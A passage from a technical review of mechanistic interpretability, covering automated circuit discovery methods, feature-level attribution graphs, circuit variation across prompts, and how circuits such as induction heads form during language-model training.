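*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) automates the search with an algorithm called ACDC. ACDC treats the network as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and MLP layers, but can also be separate queries, keys and values or single neurons. It starts with the whole network and works from the output back to the input. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one from a counterfactual prompt. If the model's predicted probabilities change by less than a chosen threshold, it permanently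 deletes the edge.

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where GPT-2 small predicts an end year later than 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and all 68 belonged to a circuit researchers had already found by hand. The results vary with the threshold, the performance measure and the counterfactual prompts. ACDC also tends to miss components that lower the probability of the right answer, although these are part of the mechanism.

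Redundancy is also a problem here. If two edges carry the same information, ACDC can delete whichever it tests first, because the other still works. The remaining edge then looks essential. Someone who tests only one of these edges could conclude that it is essential or that it does nothing, depending on the search order.

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. For an edge with signal e and a performance measure L, the estimate is

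(e_counterfactual − e_original) · ∂L/∂e

This is the change in the signal multiplied by the slope of L at the original signal, so it is accurate only if L is close to linear between the original and changed signals. On a task about Python documentation, the estimates matched real patching poorly (R² = 0.27). The method still recovered hand-found circuits better than ACDC overall, though the people who found those circuits may also have missed edges.

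The approximation is worst when a head already puts nearly all its attention on one position. Suppose a head chooses between two positions with otherwise equal scores, and an earlier head's signal raises the correct one's score by 7. The correct position then receives 99.9 percent of the attention, and removing the signal would cut this to 50 percent. But the attention curve is almost flat at 99.9 percent, so a linear estimate from its slope there predicts a drop of only 0.6 percentage points. Elhage and colleagues warned in 2021 that, for this reason, gradients could hide the previous-token head's role in induction.

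The EAP-IG variant averages the slope over several inputs between the original and the counterfactual. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, instead weight each slope by how far the signal moved in that step, and get more consistent circuits across repeated samples of prompts. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) keeps the single-slope estimate but corrects it for curvature, the source of most of its error.

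All these estimates score each edge separately, so the highest-scoring edges may not connect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that EAP-IG circuits for a copying task kept only 2 to 15 percent of the full model's accuracy when the model had more than 160 million parameters, while ACDC circuits of the same size kept 79 to 99 percent. Edge pruning instead uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, optimizing over all of them together. According to *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025), edge pruning recovers circuits more faithfully, but it takes more memory and requires changes to the model's architecture.

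### Features as nodes

An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, many with several unrelated meanings, so an edge between two layers says little about what passes along it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replace the layer with a transcoder, a wider network trained to produce the same outputs with few of its units active at a time. These units are the features, and they serve as nodes. At the same position, an earlier feature i contributes to a later feature j

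zᵢ × (dᵢ · eⱼ)

where zᵢ is the activation of the earlier feature, dᵢ is the direction it adds to the stream, and eⱼ holds the later feature's input weights. The dot product depends only on the weights and shows whether a link is possible. The activation shows how strongly the earlier feature uses it on a particular text. For a question about composition, this separation is very convenient.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to draw attribution graphs, which show how features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The features come from cross-layer transcoders, which let a feature write to all later layers. Error nodes in the graph represent whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.

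These methods describe a substitute for the model, which may work differently from the model itself. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied attribution graphs to the end-year task in GPT-2 small. It found features that promote large numbers, but some hardly responded to the start year, whereas the neurons in the hand-found circuit had responded to it clearly. One feature promoted 62 even when the war began in year 90 of the century. So an edge in an attribution graph still needs to be tested in the original model.

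Attribution graphs also treat the attention pattern as fixed on each prompt. They can show what a head moves, and therefore value composition, but they can't show why it attends where it does, so they omit query and key composition, including the central link in the induction circuit. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features.

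### Different wordings, different circuits

Most circuit searches average over many prompts, which assumes that the model handles all of them in the same way. Wu and colleagues traced circuits separately for 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence templates, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none between groups. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task, because there are too many ways to phrase it.

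Franco and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts on the task with Mary and John. To trace each circuit, they identified the signals that made a head attend to a token by removing the most influential ones until the attention fell below a threshold. They then did the same for the heads that sent those signals. In GPT-2 small, the circuits formed two clear groups, depending on which name came first. In Pythia-160M, the circuits depended more on surface wording.

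One name mover head in GPT-2 small appears in both groups but receives different signals. When the correct name comes second, four earlier heads mark it as something like the second item in a pair. When it comes first, that mark doesn't help, and the head responds to more general cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best. But the signals themselves differ numerically, which a list of the heads involved would not have shown.

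Circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, using tokens of different frequencies in five Pythia models. Circuits for rare and common tokens differed, but so did circuits from repeated extractions with tokens of the same frequency. Edges found only for one frequency range generally helped on the others too. In the four larger models, a core of edges shared across most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The same procedure did find a difference in small transformers that followed two different rules, so the tests were not too weak to detect one.

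That study varied the frequency of the tokens, not the wording, so it doesn't contradict Wu and colleagues. But it means that two circuits that share hardly any edges could still do the same thing. How different they look also depends on the size of the nodes. When *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) retraced circuits on paraphrased prompts, the edges changed considerably, but the overlap in components stayed above 45 percent in every case. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that give instructions with prompts that give examples. On average, the two kinds of prompt shared 73 percent of the attention heads that represent the task, and those heads produced the same outputs.

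Speaking of "the" constituent circuit for a task is therefore risky unless one says which texts it handles. A model might find the key's owner through one set of heads when the text says "Ann owns the key" and through another when it says "the key belongs to Ann". If both sets pass the name to the home circuit in the same form, treating them as versions of one constituent seems reasonable. If the home circuit needs a different signal from each, the model has two links, and training may have built them at different times. Researchers could test this by taking the signal produced by one wording, substituting it on the same edge under the other wording, and checking whether the home circuit still gives the right city.

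The German neuron might likewise feed the completion of some phrases through one set of late neurons and the completion of other phrases through another. An average over the 189 trigrams can't distinguish these cases.

### Order and independence

Composition scores, patching and attribution graphs, like ablation, describe a network at a single point in training. They can't show which of two linked circuits formed first or whether either was useful before they were linked.

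The circuit for Mary and John could be second-order. Its induction heads also work on repeated sequences of random tokens, so they have a use outside the circuit. GPT-2 small may have learned to continue repeated sequences first and later used the same heads to locate a repeated name. But the heads might instead have formed while already helping with names, or the name movers might have come first and relied on some other cue. Path patching on the finished model can't show which of these happened.

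## How can one tell that the parts came first and worked alone?

Only checkpoints saved during training can show that the parts came first and worked alone. Researchers have to track how well each of the two parts works and how much the model relies on the link between them, starting before the link forms.

### Dating the parts and the link

Suppose researchers have a checkpoint from every 1,000 training steps of the invented model that finds the city where the key's owner lives. At each checkpoint, they ablate the owner circuit and measure how much the loss rises on owner questions, then do the same with the home circuit and home questions. They also cut the link and measure how much the loss rises on two-step questions. A rise of two bits means the model has gone from always answering correctly to guessing.

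| Step | Owner questions, owner circuit ablated | Home questions, home circuit ablated | Two-step questions, link cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0 bits | 0.0 bits | 0.0 bits |
| 2,000 | 1.5 bits | 0.2 bits | 0.0 bits |
| 3,000 | 1.9 bits | 1.7 bits | 0.0 bits |
| 4,000 | 2.0 bits | 1.9 bits | 0.6 bits |
| 5,000 | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits | 2.0 bits |

At step 3,000, both circuits already perform their own functions and the model doesn't yet use the link between them, so the final circuit is second-order. The first and last checkpoints alone would show only three values going from zero to two, which could also happen if the parts had formed together.

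Each column is a progress measure, a quantity that tracks how far one internal mechanism has formed, separately from overall performance. Progress measures are best known from small transformers that learn to add numbers modulo a fixed number. Such a model first memorises its training examples. Much later, its accuracy on new examples jumps, a change called grokking. Researchers worked out the general method the finished model uses. They then measured the model's loss at each checkpoint with only that method available, and its loss on the training examples with that method removed. Both measures showed the general circuit forming slowly, well before accuracy on new examples improved. The jump came when the memorised solution faded and stopped interfering.

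A measure derived from the finished circuit can make a part seem to have formed later than it did. This happens if the model did the same job by a different method early in training, because the measure would be near zero during that period.

Training a probe at every checkpoint is easier, but a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that this approach assumes that changes in a probe's performance directly reflect what the model has acquired. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) tests for use more directly in seven language models. At each checkpoint, it keeps a few components of a layer's activity, feeds this reduced version back into the original model, and checks whether the later layers still behave as before. It distinguishes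 this from testing whether a classifier can decode the information.

Ablating a part can mislead too, because removing almost anything from a small model does some damage. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore compare each circuit with a random set of components of the same size and types:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

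Even a circuit that passes this test may not be specific to its task. In five trained models, Li and Subramani removed circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing the circuits of other tasks. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. So if ablating the owner circuit at step 3,000 hurt home questions as much as owner questions, the researchers would have found a circuit that the model needs in general, not one specific to owner questions.

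### Sparse checkpoints and misleading curves

Most Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens, apart. If a part and its link both form between two neighbouring checkpoints, nobody can tell which formed first. Links that form slowly are therefore easier to date. The German neuron's influence on the trigrams grew over most of training, so the checkpoints captured a long period when it was still small. If training had joined the same parts within a few hundred steps, the checkpoints might have missed that period. The only known rate of joining comes from a case that was easy to see, so it is weak evidence of how fast training usually joins circuits.

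The choice of measure can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model's accuracy on each token rises from 80 to 90 to 98 percent, and errors are independent, its accuracy on whole answers rises from 11 to 35 to 82 percent. A threshold of 80 percent on whole answers then assigns a single date to an ability that was improving gradually. Dating a part by whole-answer accuracy and the link by the loss would be especially misleading, because the part could easily seem to form after the link only because its measure responds later.

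Logarithmic time axes have a similar effect on graphs. A change that lasts from step 50,000 to step 100,000 takes up 35 percent of Pythia's training but only about 6 percent of the width of a logarithmic axis that starts at step 1.

### Following features across checkpoints

If a circuit's parts are features rather than single neurons, researchers have to recognise the same feature at different checkpoints. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features and rebuilds a model's activity from a few of them at a time. Training one for each checkpoint gives dictionaries that number their features differently. According to He and colleagues, matching these dictionaries is error-prone because those trained from different random starts learn partly different features. In their study of the readout, they fitted one dictionary to all the checkpoints, so each feature kept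 the same number throughout.

Crosscoders do the same for a layer's activity. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained them on 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints. If a_t(x) is the model's activity at checkpoint t on token x, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σ_t E_t a_t(x) + b)

â_t(x) = D_t f(x) + c_t

The encoders E_t combine the activity from all checkpoints into one list of feature activations f(x), and the nonlinear function σ keeps most of them at zero. Each checkpoint's decoder D_t then rebuilds that checkpoint's activity. The terms b and c_t are constants. A feature's decoder norm at a checkpoint is the length of its column in D_t. Training penalises active features in proportion to this norm, so the norm shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help to rebuild the activity. The decoder norm is therefore a progress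 measure for every feature at once.

To check the measure, Ge and colleagues trained a separate probe to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes made fewer errors where the decoder norm was larger, with a mean correlation of −0.87. Most features that weren't present in the untrained network began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and others gradually. They usually lasted more than 60 percent of the checkpoints, which is nearly all of those from step 1,000 onwards.

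The features' directions changed sharply around step 1,000. A typical feature's direction before that step was almost perpendicular to its direction afterwards, and then it rotated only slowly. If a feature's direction turns by 90 degrees, a later component stops receiving it unless the component's input weights turn too. Links formed before step 1,000 may therefore be rare in these models, though nobody seems to have checked.

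Decoder norms can show the order in which features appear during training. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, and features for continuing repeated sequences appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. But a feature's decoder norm shows only that the feature is present, not that the model uses it.

*Crosscoding Through Time* uses the relative indirect effect to measure how much a model uses a feature at each of three checkpoints. For each checkpoint, it estimates how much the model's preference for the correct verb form would fall if the feature were set to zero, then divides the size of that estimate by the sum of the three sizes. For a feature in Pythia-1B that responds to "man", the shares were 0.52 after one billion training tokens, 0.01 after four billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. The feature seems to have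 lost nearly all its influence on agreement and later regained it, which a comparison of only the first and last checkpoints would have missed. The shares always add up to one, so they don't show how large the effect was. The researchers therefore examined only the ten features with the largest effects at each checkpoint.

Neither method measures a link. Each crosscoder covers one layer, so to study a link between layers, researchers would have to follow a feature in each layer and patch the edge between the two features at every checkpoint. The compute a crosscoder needs also grows in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so adding more to fill the gaps between them takes a lot of compute.

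### The same circuit with different heads

A circuit can keep doing the same job while its components change, as the subject-verb agreement circuit in Pythia-1b did. Ge and colleagues saw something similar among features in Pythia-160M. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training. Two of them detect the end of a phrase like "near the desk", and the newer of the two does so more accurately.

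*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) examines whether the algorithm changes when heads join or leave a circuit. Using the task with Mary and John, the researchers worked out the algorithm in the trained Pythia-160m, devised measures of whether a model was carrying it out, and applied those measures at earlier checkpoints. One measure used path patching to test how much the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name act through the name movers. The algorithm was more stable than the set of heads that carried it out.

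Finding the same algorithm isn't quite enough to show that part of a second-order circuit once worked alone. A new home circuit might have replaced the old one and depended on the owner circuit from the start, in which case the new one never worked alone. It seems reasonable to count a changing circuit as one circuit if it does the same job at every checkpoint and keeps most of its components from each checkpoint to the next. If the checkpoints are far apart, gradual turnover and outright replacement may look the same.

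Li and Subramani provide some data on circuit stability during training, though they compared circuits across examples rather than across time. They traced circuits for six tasks at ten checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters trained on roughly four trillion tokens. For each of 500 examples per task, they defined the circuit as the top-scoring 10 percent of the model's 272 heads and MLP blocks. They then calculated what share of each example's circuit was components that appeared in at least 95 percent of the circuits for that task.

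This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44 to 67 percent depending on the task. Most of the decline came between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main training stage, the share was 19 to 26 percent on the task with Mary and John, 7 to 19 percent on addition, at most 15 percent on three sets of multiple-choice questions, and at most 7 percent on Boolean logic.

A stable set of important components at an early checkpoint doesn't show that a working circuit exists there. The model was close to chance on addition and the multiple-choice questions for most of training, including the period when the circuits found for those tasks were most consistent. So the circuits didn't necessarily form early and then dissolve. They may have looked consistent because a barely trained model sends every prompt through the same few MLP blocks.

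The task with Mary and John is the clearest exception. In one version of the test, each example's circuit included the top-scoring 30 percent of components instead of 10 percent. The components that recurred in at least 95 percent of these circuits had a necessity of 50 to 70 percent from nine billion tokens into training until the end of the main stage. After a final stage of training on curated text, the necessity of such components was 9 to 13 percent. Testing only the finished model would have made these shared components look unimportant, although the model had relied on such components for trillions of tokens.

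### An order among 91 tasks

Testing what a model can do at each checkpoint takes much less work than tracing its circuits. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such test of learning order in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as putting a word into capitals or giving the plural of a noun, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They gave all 91 tasks to models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 checkpoints per model. They counted a task as learned at the first checkpoint where accuracy exceeded a fixed threshold, usually 80 percent.

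Composite tasks emerged no earlier than either of their component tasks in 54 of 76 cases, counting ties. In 19 cases the composite emerged before one of its components, and in three it emerged before both. Checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart, so tasks that tied may have emerged in either order.

The three strongest exceptions all involve the first-letter task. Liu and colleagues don't explain them, but the prompts suggest a reason. The example for the simple task is a whole sentence, "the cat went up the tree", with the answer "t". The composites ask for the first letter of a single word after changing it, which may be easier. Some also have a shortcut. The first letter of a reversed word is the last letter of the original, so a model can pass that composite without being able to reverse a word. Exceptions of this kind are better evidence about the design of the tasks than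 about the order in which mechanisms form.

The models also learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. That figure depends on the fixed accuracy threshold. When Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached half of its own best accuracy, the average fell to 0.53, and the least similar pair had a correlation of only 0.085. They argue that relative thresholds are a poor guide, because a model that never gets beyond 10 percent accuracy would count as having learned the task at 5 percent. This objection is fair, but fixed thresholds partly measure how hard each task is, and difficulty alone could lead the models to learn the tasks in a similar order.

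Liu and colleagues suggest that crossing a fixed threshold on a task plausibly marks the formation of a circuit for it. But the order in which tasks cross the threshold is weak evidence about links between circuits. Suppose a model gets each of two steps right with probability p, makes independent errors, and has been able to chain the steps from the start. It then gets the composite task right with probability p². The simple tasks reach 80 percent when p is 0.80, but the composite reaches it only when p is about 0.89, so it emerges later even though the model could always chain the steps.

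The order in which a model learns the tasks also doesn't show that it uses the circuits for the simple tasks when it solves the composite. It might learn to go straight from "run" to "RUNNING" after seeing many headlines. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work that found both stepwise and direct processing in models, and they say that their chains describe how they built the tasks, not what happens inside the model.

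The researchers looked inside the models in one way, by extracting a function vector for each task, which summarizes the model's internal activity when it answers correctly. They could predict a composite's accuracy curve fairly well from the curves of tasks with similar function vectors, with average R² values of about 0.68 to 0.84. When they used only simple tasks, the average error rose by 0.135 on a scale from zero to one. So composites have something in common that simple tasks lack. This could be the difficulty of forming links or something more superficial. Similar function vectors also don't show that one task's circuit feeds another's.

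Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, changed what a model learned first. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 2.5 billion tokens of formal logical derivations, replaced its token embeddings and output layer, and then trained it on about 100 billion tokens of web text. On 17 of Liu and colleagues' tasks, it reached an average accuracy of 80 percent with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than a model without the earlier training. By the end of training, it averaged 87.4 percent, compared with 77.3 percent for the other model. Earlier training on sorting and set operations instead of logic did not help, and accuracy was 76.8 percent.

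The comparison slightly favours the models with earlier training, because the researchers kept only tasks on which at least one of those models reached 80 percent. This selection probably doesn't explain a gap as large as ten points. The comparison shows that early training can speed up later learning, but not how. The model may have reused circuits for logical derivation, or its weights may just have been a better starting point for forming new circuits. Cheng and colleagues found lasting differences in the overall geometry of the model's activity, but they did not trace any circuits.

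### Grammar before unscrambling

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2025), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, studied the order of learning in an artificial language, where they knew exactly what there was to learn. Its sentences follow a grammar and respect type constraints, which specify the properties each entity can have. For example, a man can walk but a telephone can't. The training data was mostly ordinary sentences. In one tenth of the data, the model had to unscramble a sentence, and in another tenth it had to write a sentence containing given words.

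The model began producing grammatical sentences after about 100 training iterations. At about 1,000 iterations, as its grammar reached its best level, it suddenly learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together. Shortly afterwards, its performance on both narrower tasks improved sharply. The gain in unscrambling came from sentences that require only the grammar and knowledge of which words go together. Performance on sentences with descriptive properties, such as "tall", improved later and more slowly. Eventually the model accepted more combinations of entity and description than it could have memorised, so it must have generalised from the pairs it had seen.

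Lubana and colleagues explain this last stage with percolation, the theory of when scattered connections join into one large cluster. Let there be E entities and K properties, and let p be the probability that training has already shown a given pair together. An entity is then connected to about pK properties, and each of those to about pE other entities. Going from entities to properties and back multiplies the number of connected entities by about p²EK. A large cluster becomes possible when this product exceeds one, so the threshold is

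p_c = 1/√(EK)

The threshold is about √(EK) entity-property pairs, where E is the number of entities and K is the number of properties. The standard language has 900 entities and 18,000 properties, so its threshold is about 4,000 pairs. Above it, the model could use chains of shared properties to infer that two entities belong to the same class, even if it has never seen a particular entity and property together.

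If the number of pairs seen grows in proportion to training time, four times as many properties should double the time until this happens. The experiments matched that prediction for descriptive constraints. The time until the model began to unscramble descriptive sentences grew much faster, as the number of properties to the power 3/2, so four times as many properties made it eight times as long. Lubana and colleagues do not explain this, but suspect that the model also needs time to learn a circuit for unscrambling that works on top of the grammar and constraints.

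That would fit a new part formed on an older one, but percolation doesn't test this, because its connections are between entities and properties in the data, not between circuits in the network. The order of improvements doesn't test it either. A model can't unscramble a sentence correctly without respecting its grammar, so unscrambling has to come later whether it uses the existing grammar circuit or a separate copy. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find the components that keep ordinary sentences grammatical before unscrambling improves, then check whether the unscrambling circuit later takes their output as its input.

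## Do induction circuits form this way, and what is built on them?

Induction circuits meet only part of the definition of a second-order circuit. In a small language model that researchers tracked closely during training, previous-token heads began to form about 2,000 steps before the induction heads that use them. But the weights linking the two had started to align even earlier, and the previous-token heads may have done a different job before the induction heads formed. A complete induction circuit is a better candidate for a component of a second-order circuit, because it is useful by itself from early in training and several other circuits depend on it.

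### The circuit on four words

Take the text "Mrs Dursley thanked Mrs", and suppose that each word is one token. An induction circuit predicts "Dursley" as follows:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds a copy of that token to the residual stream. The stream at "Dursley" now also contains the information that "Mrs" came before.
2. In a later layer, the induction head forms a query from the current token, the second "Mrs".
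3. The induction head forms its keys from the copies that the previous-token head added. Only the key at "Dursley" matches the query.
4. The induction head attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit.

If the match adds 5 to the attention score of "Dursley" and the other three scores are zero, "Dursley" receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 98 percent, of the attention. Without the previous-token head, the four positions have equal scores and "Dursley" receives 25 percent. One layer can't do this because its heads score each position using the token there and the current token, not the token before that position.

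The rule works for any pair of tokens, even one that never occurred in training, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identifies induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The rule can also make predictions worse. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models in the study became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" once they had induction heads, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

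The earlier part isn't always a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another mechanism in GPT-2, in which an early head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on that copy's position. The induction head then shifts the position forward by one and attends there. This uses query composition instead of key composition, so induction heads in two models may depend on different earlier parts.

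### A sudden change early in training

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers with up to 13 billion parameters through training. In those with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. During the same period, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later tokens, an ability called in-context learning. Before this period, their loss was less than 0.15 nats (0.22 bits) lower on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Afterwards it was about 0.4 nats (0.58 bits) lower, and the difference stayed at about that level for the rest of training.

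Barez and colleagues point out that the shared timing does not show that the circuit caused the improvement. Ablation gives better evidence. Ablation showed that in small models without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads, from the start of the sudden change to the end of training, so the completed circuit is useful as soon as it forms.

The sudden change says little about which part of the circuit formed first, but one experiment bears on this indirectly. Olsson and colleagues altered the attention heads so that the key at each position could include the key from the position before it:

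new key at j = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. The modification gives every head the information that a previous-token head would normally provide. With it, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, which they otherwise never acquire, and deeper models acquired it earlier than usual. So in ordinary training, the previous-token head or its link to the induction head is probably still forming during some of the time before the sudden change. If both had already been in place, supplying the information directly would have saved little time.

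### Clamping one part at a time

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the parts more directly. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same class as one of the first two. The model had to give the matching label, and because labels were assigned at random in every sequence, memorising them didn't help. The model first learned to pick one of the two labels in the sequence, which made it right half the time. After a plateau, its accuracy rose quickly to 99.99 percent as induction heads formed.

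The researchers then used clamping, which fixes chosen activations at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the network learns. For example, they made one first-layer head attend perfectly to the previous token from the first training step. This let them see how the other parts would have formed if one part had been there from the beginning, whereas ablation tests which parts a finished model needs.

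A small calculation shows why this is informative. Suppose a network's output is the product abc of three learned numbers, the target is 1, and the loss is ½(1 − abc)². Gradient descent increases a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01, so learning is very slow at first. Clamping b and c at 1 raises the rate to 0.9, and a then approaches 1 without a plateau. A plateau that survives clamping therefore suggests that at least two of the unclamped parts still depend on each other to learn.

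Singh and colleagues applied this to a network with a single second-layer head:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | What the loss did |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Copying that token forward, matching, copying the label | Much the same as with nothing clamped |
| Whole previous-token head | Matching, copying the label | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
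| Copying the label | Previous-token head, matching | Small plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying the label | Smooth fall |
| Previous-token head and copying the label | Matching | Nearly smooth fall |

They conclude that three subcircuits probably determine the timing: the previous-token head, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier researchers had focused on the first two and assumed copying was easy.

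The data determines which subcircuit delays the others. Adding classes of character made matching slower to learn but didn't slow copying, while adding labels made copying much slower to learn but didn't slow matching. Singh and colleagues suggest that a large vocabulary could delay induction heads in language models for the same reason.

Clamping also shows that a ready-made previous-token head would not be enough to make the circuit second-order, because the induction head's matching and copying still had to develop together. The experiment therefore resembles a new part forming on an old one, rather than two working parts joining.

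The unclamped networks had a lot of redundancy. Three first-layer heads attended to the previous token, and each alone could bring at least one of the strongest induction heads above chance. Removing the strongest induction head lowered accuracy by only one or two percentage points, because the weaker ones together could replace it. Ablating a single previous-token head at an early checkpoint could therefore make that head look useless when it was not.

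### What forms first in artificial tasks

Copying may be useful before matching works. In Singh and colleagues' task, guessing at random among all five labels gives a loss of 2.3 bits, and copying one of the two labels in the sequence at random lowers it to 1 bit. Early in training, the first-layer heads contributed directly to the answers, perhaps through simple associations between tokens, but by the end they no longer did. The network seems to have had a cruder way to copy labels before it had an induction circuit.

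*Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti et al., 2023) describes a compatible order in a simplified two-layer transformer, trained on data in which some token pairs were the same in every sequence and others were specific to one. The model learned the fixed pairs quickly and the induction circuit more slowly. Within the circuit, learning ran roughly backwards from the output, starting with the second layer's output weights, then the matching, and then the attention to the previous token. The output weights can be learned first because a head that spreads its attention evenly can still make tokens from the sequence slightly more likely.

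In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that training in a modified transformer stays within a 19-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head took to emerge grew with the square of the context length, so doubling the context length roughly quadrupled the time.

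A follow-up, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, adds memorised associations between tokens. The model learns these before the induction circuit, and they slow the circuit down, because there is little left to gain on text that the model can already predict from memory. Let r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and let v be the share of common tokens whose successor differs from the usual one. Once the memorised associations are strong, they multiply the gradient that builds the induction circuit by about

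r + (1 − r)v

With r = 0.1 and v = 0.2, this is 0.28, so the circuit receives just over a quarter of the gradient it would otherwise have. The memorised associations formed first and were useful, but they compete with the induction circuit and are not part of it. Two competing mechanisms can therefore appear one after the other, as the stages of a second-order circuit would, even though the later one is not built from the earlier one.

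None of these artificial tasks can settle whether previous-token heads normally have an independent use, because knowing the previous token helps with little besides induction in these tasks. In ordinary text, the previous two tokens often predict the next one, so a previous-token head could lower the loss without induction.

### Previous-token heads came first in ordinary text

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a two-layer model with about three million parameters and no MLP layers on ordinary text. They divided its training into stages, ending each one where their estimate of the local learning coefficient briefly levelled off. This coefficient is lower when there are more ways to change the weights without raising the loss. Let V be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the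 minimum. As ε shrinks, V shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the coefficient. For two weights x and y, a loss of x² + y² gives λ = 1, but a loss of x² gives λ = ½, because changing y doesn't affect the loss.

The model first learned which token tends to follow each token, and from step 900 it learned common longer phrases. The two previous-token heads of the later induction circuit began to form in the stage that started at step 6,500. The two induction heads followed in the stage from step 8,500 to step 17,000, and in-context learning improved as they formed. The seemingly single, sudden change in the loss therefore consisted of at least two developments in this model.

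This is fairly good evidence that the previous-token heads existed before the induction heads. Ge and colleagues saw the same order among features in Pythia-6.9B. But it isn't evidence that two finished parts joined, because the induction heads did not exist before the link. Hoogland and colleagues calculated composition scores from the weights, and these suggest that the link began to form before either part worked. The scores between the future previous-token heads and the future induction heads started to rise between steps 900 and 6,500, before the model's predictions or attention patterns showed any measurable sign of induction. The model may not have used this link until much later, but in a second-order circuit one would expect the parts to work before the weights between them line up.

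The induction heads also formed at different times. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on the same model, reports in an appendix that one formed several thousand steps before the other. The previous-token heads were probably already part of a working induction circuit when the slower head formed. If the slower head used the same signal, it was a new part built on an old one, regardless of how the faster head formed.

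The public Pythia checkpoints are too far apart to repeat this comparison. The models' induction heads emerge close to step 1,000, and the neighbouring checkpoints are at steps 512 and 2,000.

### An earlier job for the previous-token heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that both previous-token heads began as simple n-gram heads. To find out what a head did, they ablated it at a given checkpoint and examined the tokens whose loss rose most. At step 8,500, before the two heads became previous-token heads, the tokens that depended on them were mostly the ends of common phrases. By the end of training, their roles had changed.

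So the heads were useful before the induction circuit formed. Whether the circuit's first part was also useful depends on how the heads predicted the phrases. A head can help complete a three-token phrase by copying the first token to the position of the second, where the unembedding matrix can use it directly. If the heads worked this way, they already performed the computation that the induction heads later needed, and training reused a working part. But if they responded to specific tokens by predicting specific next tokens, training changed what they computed.

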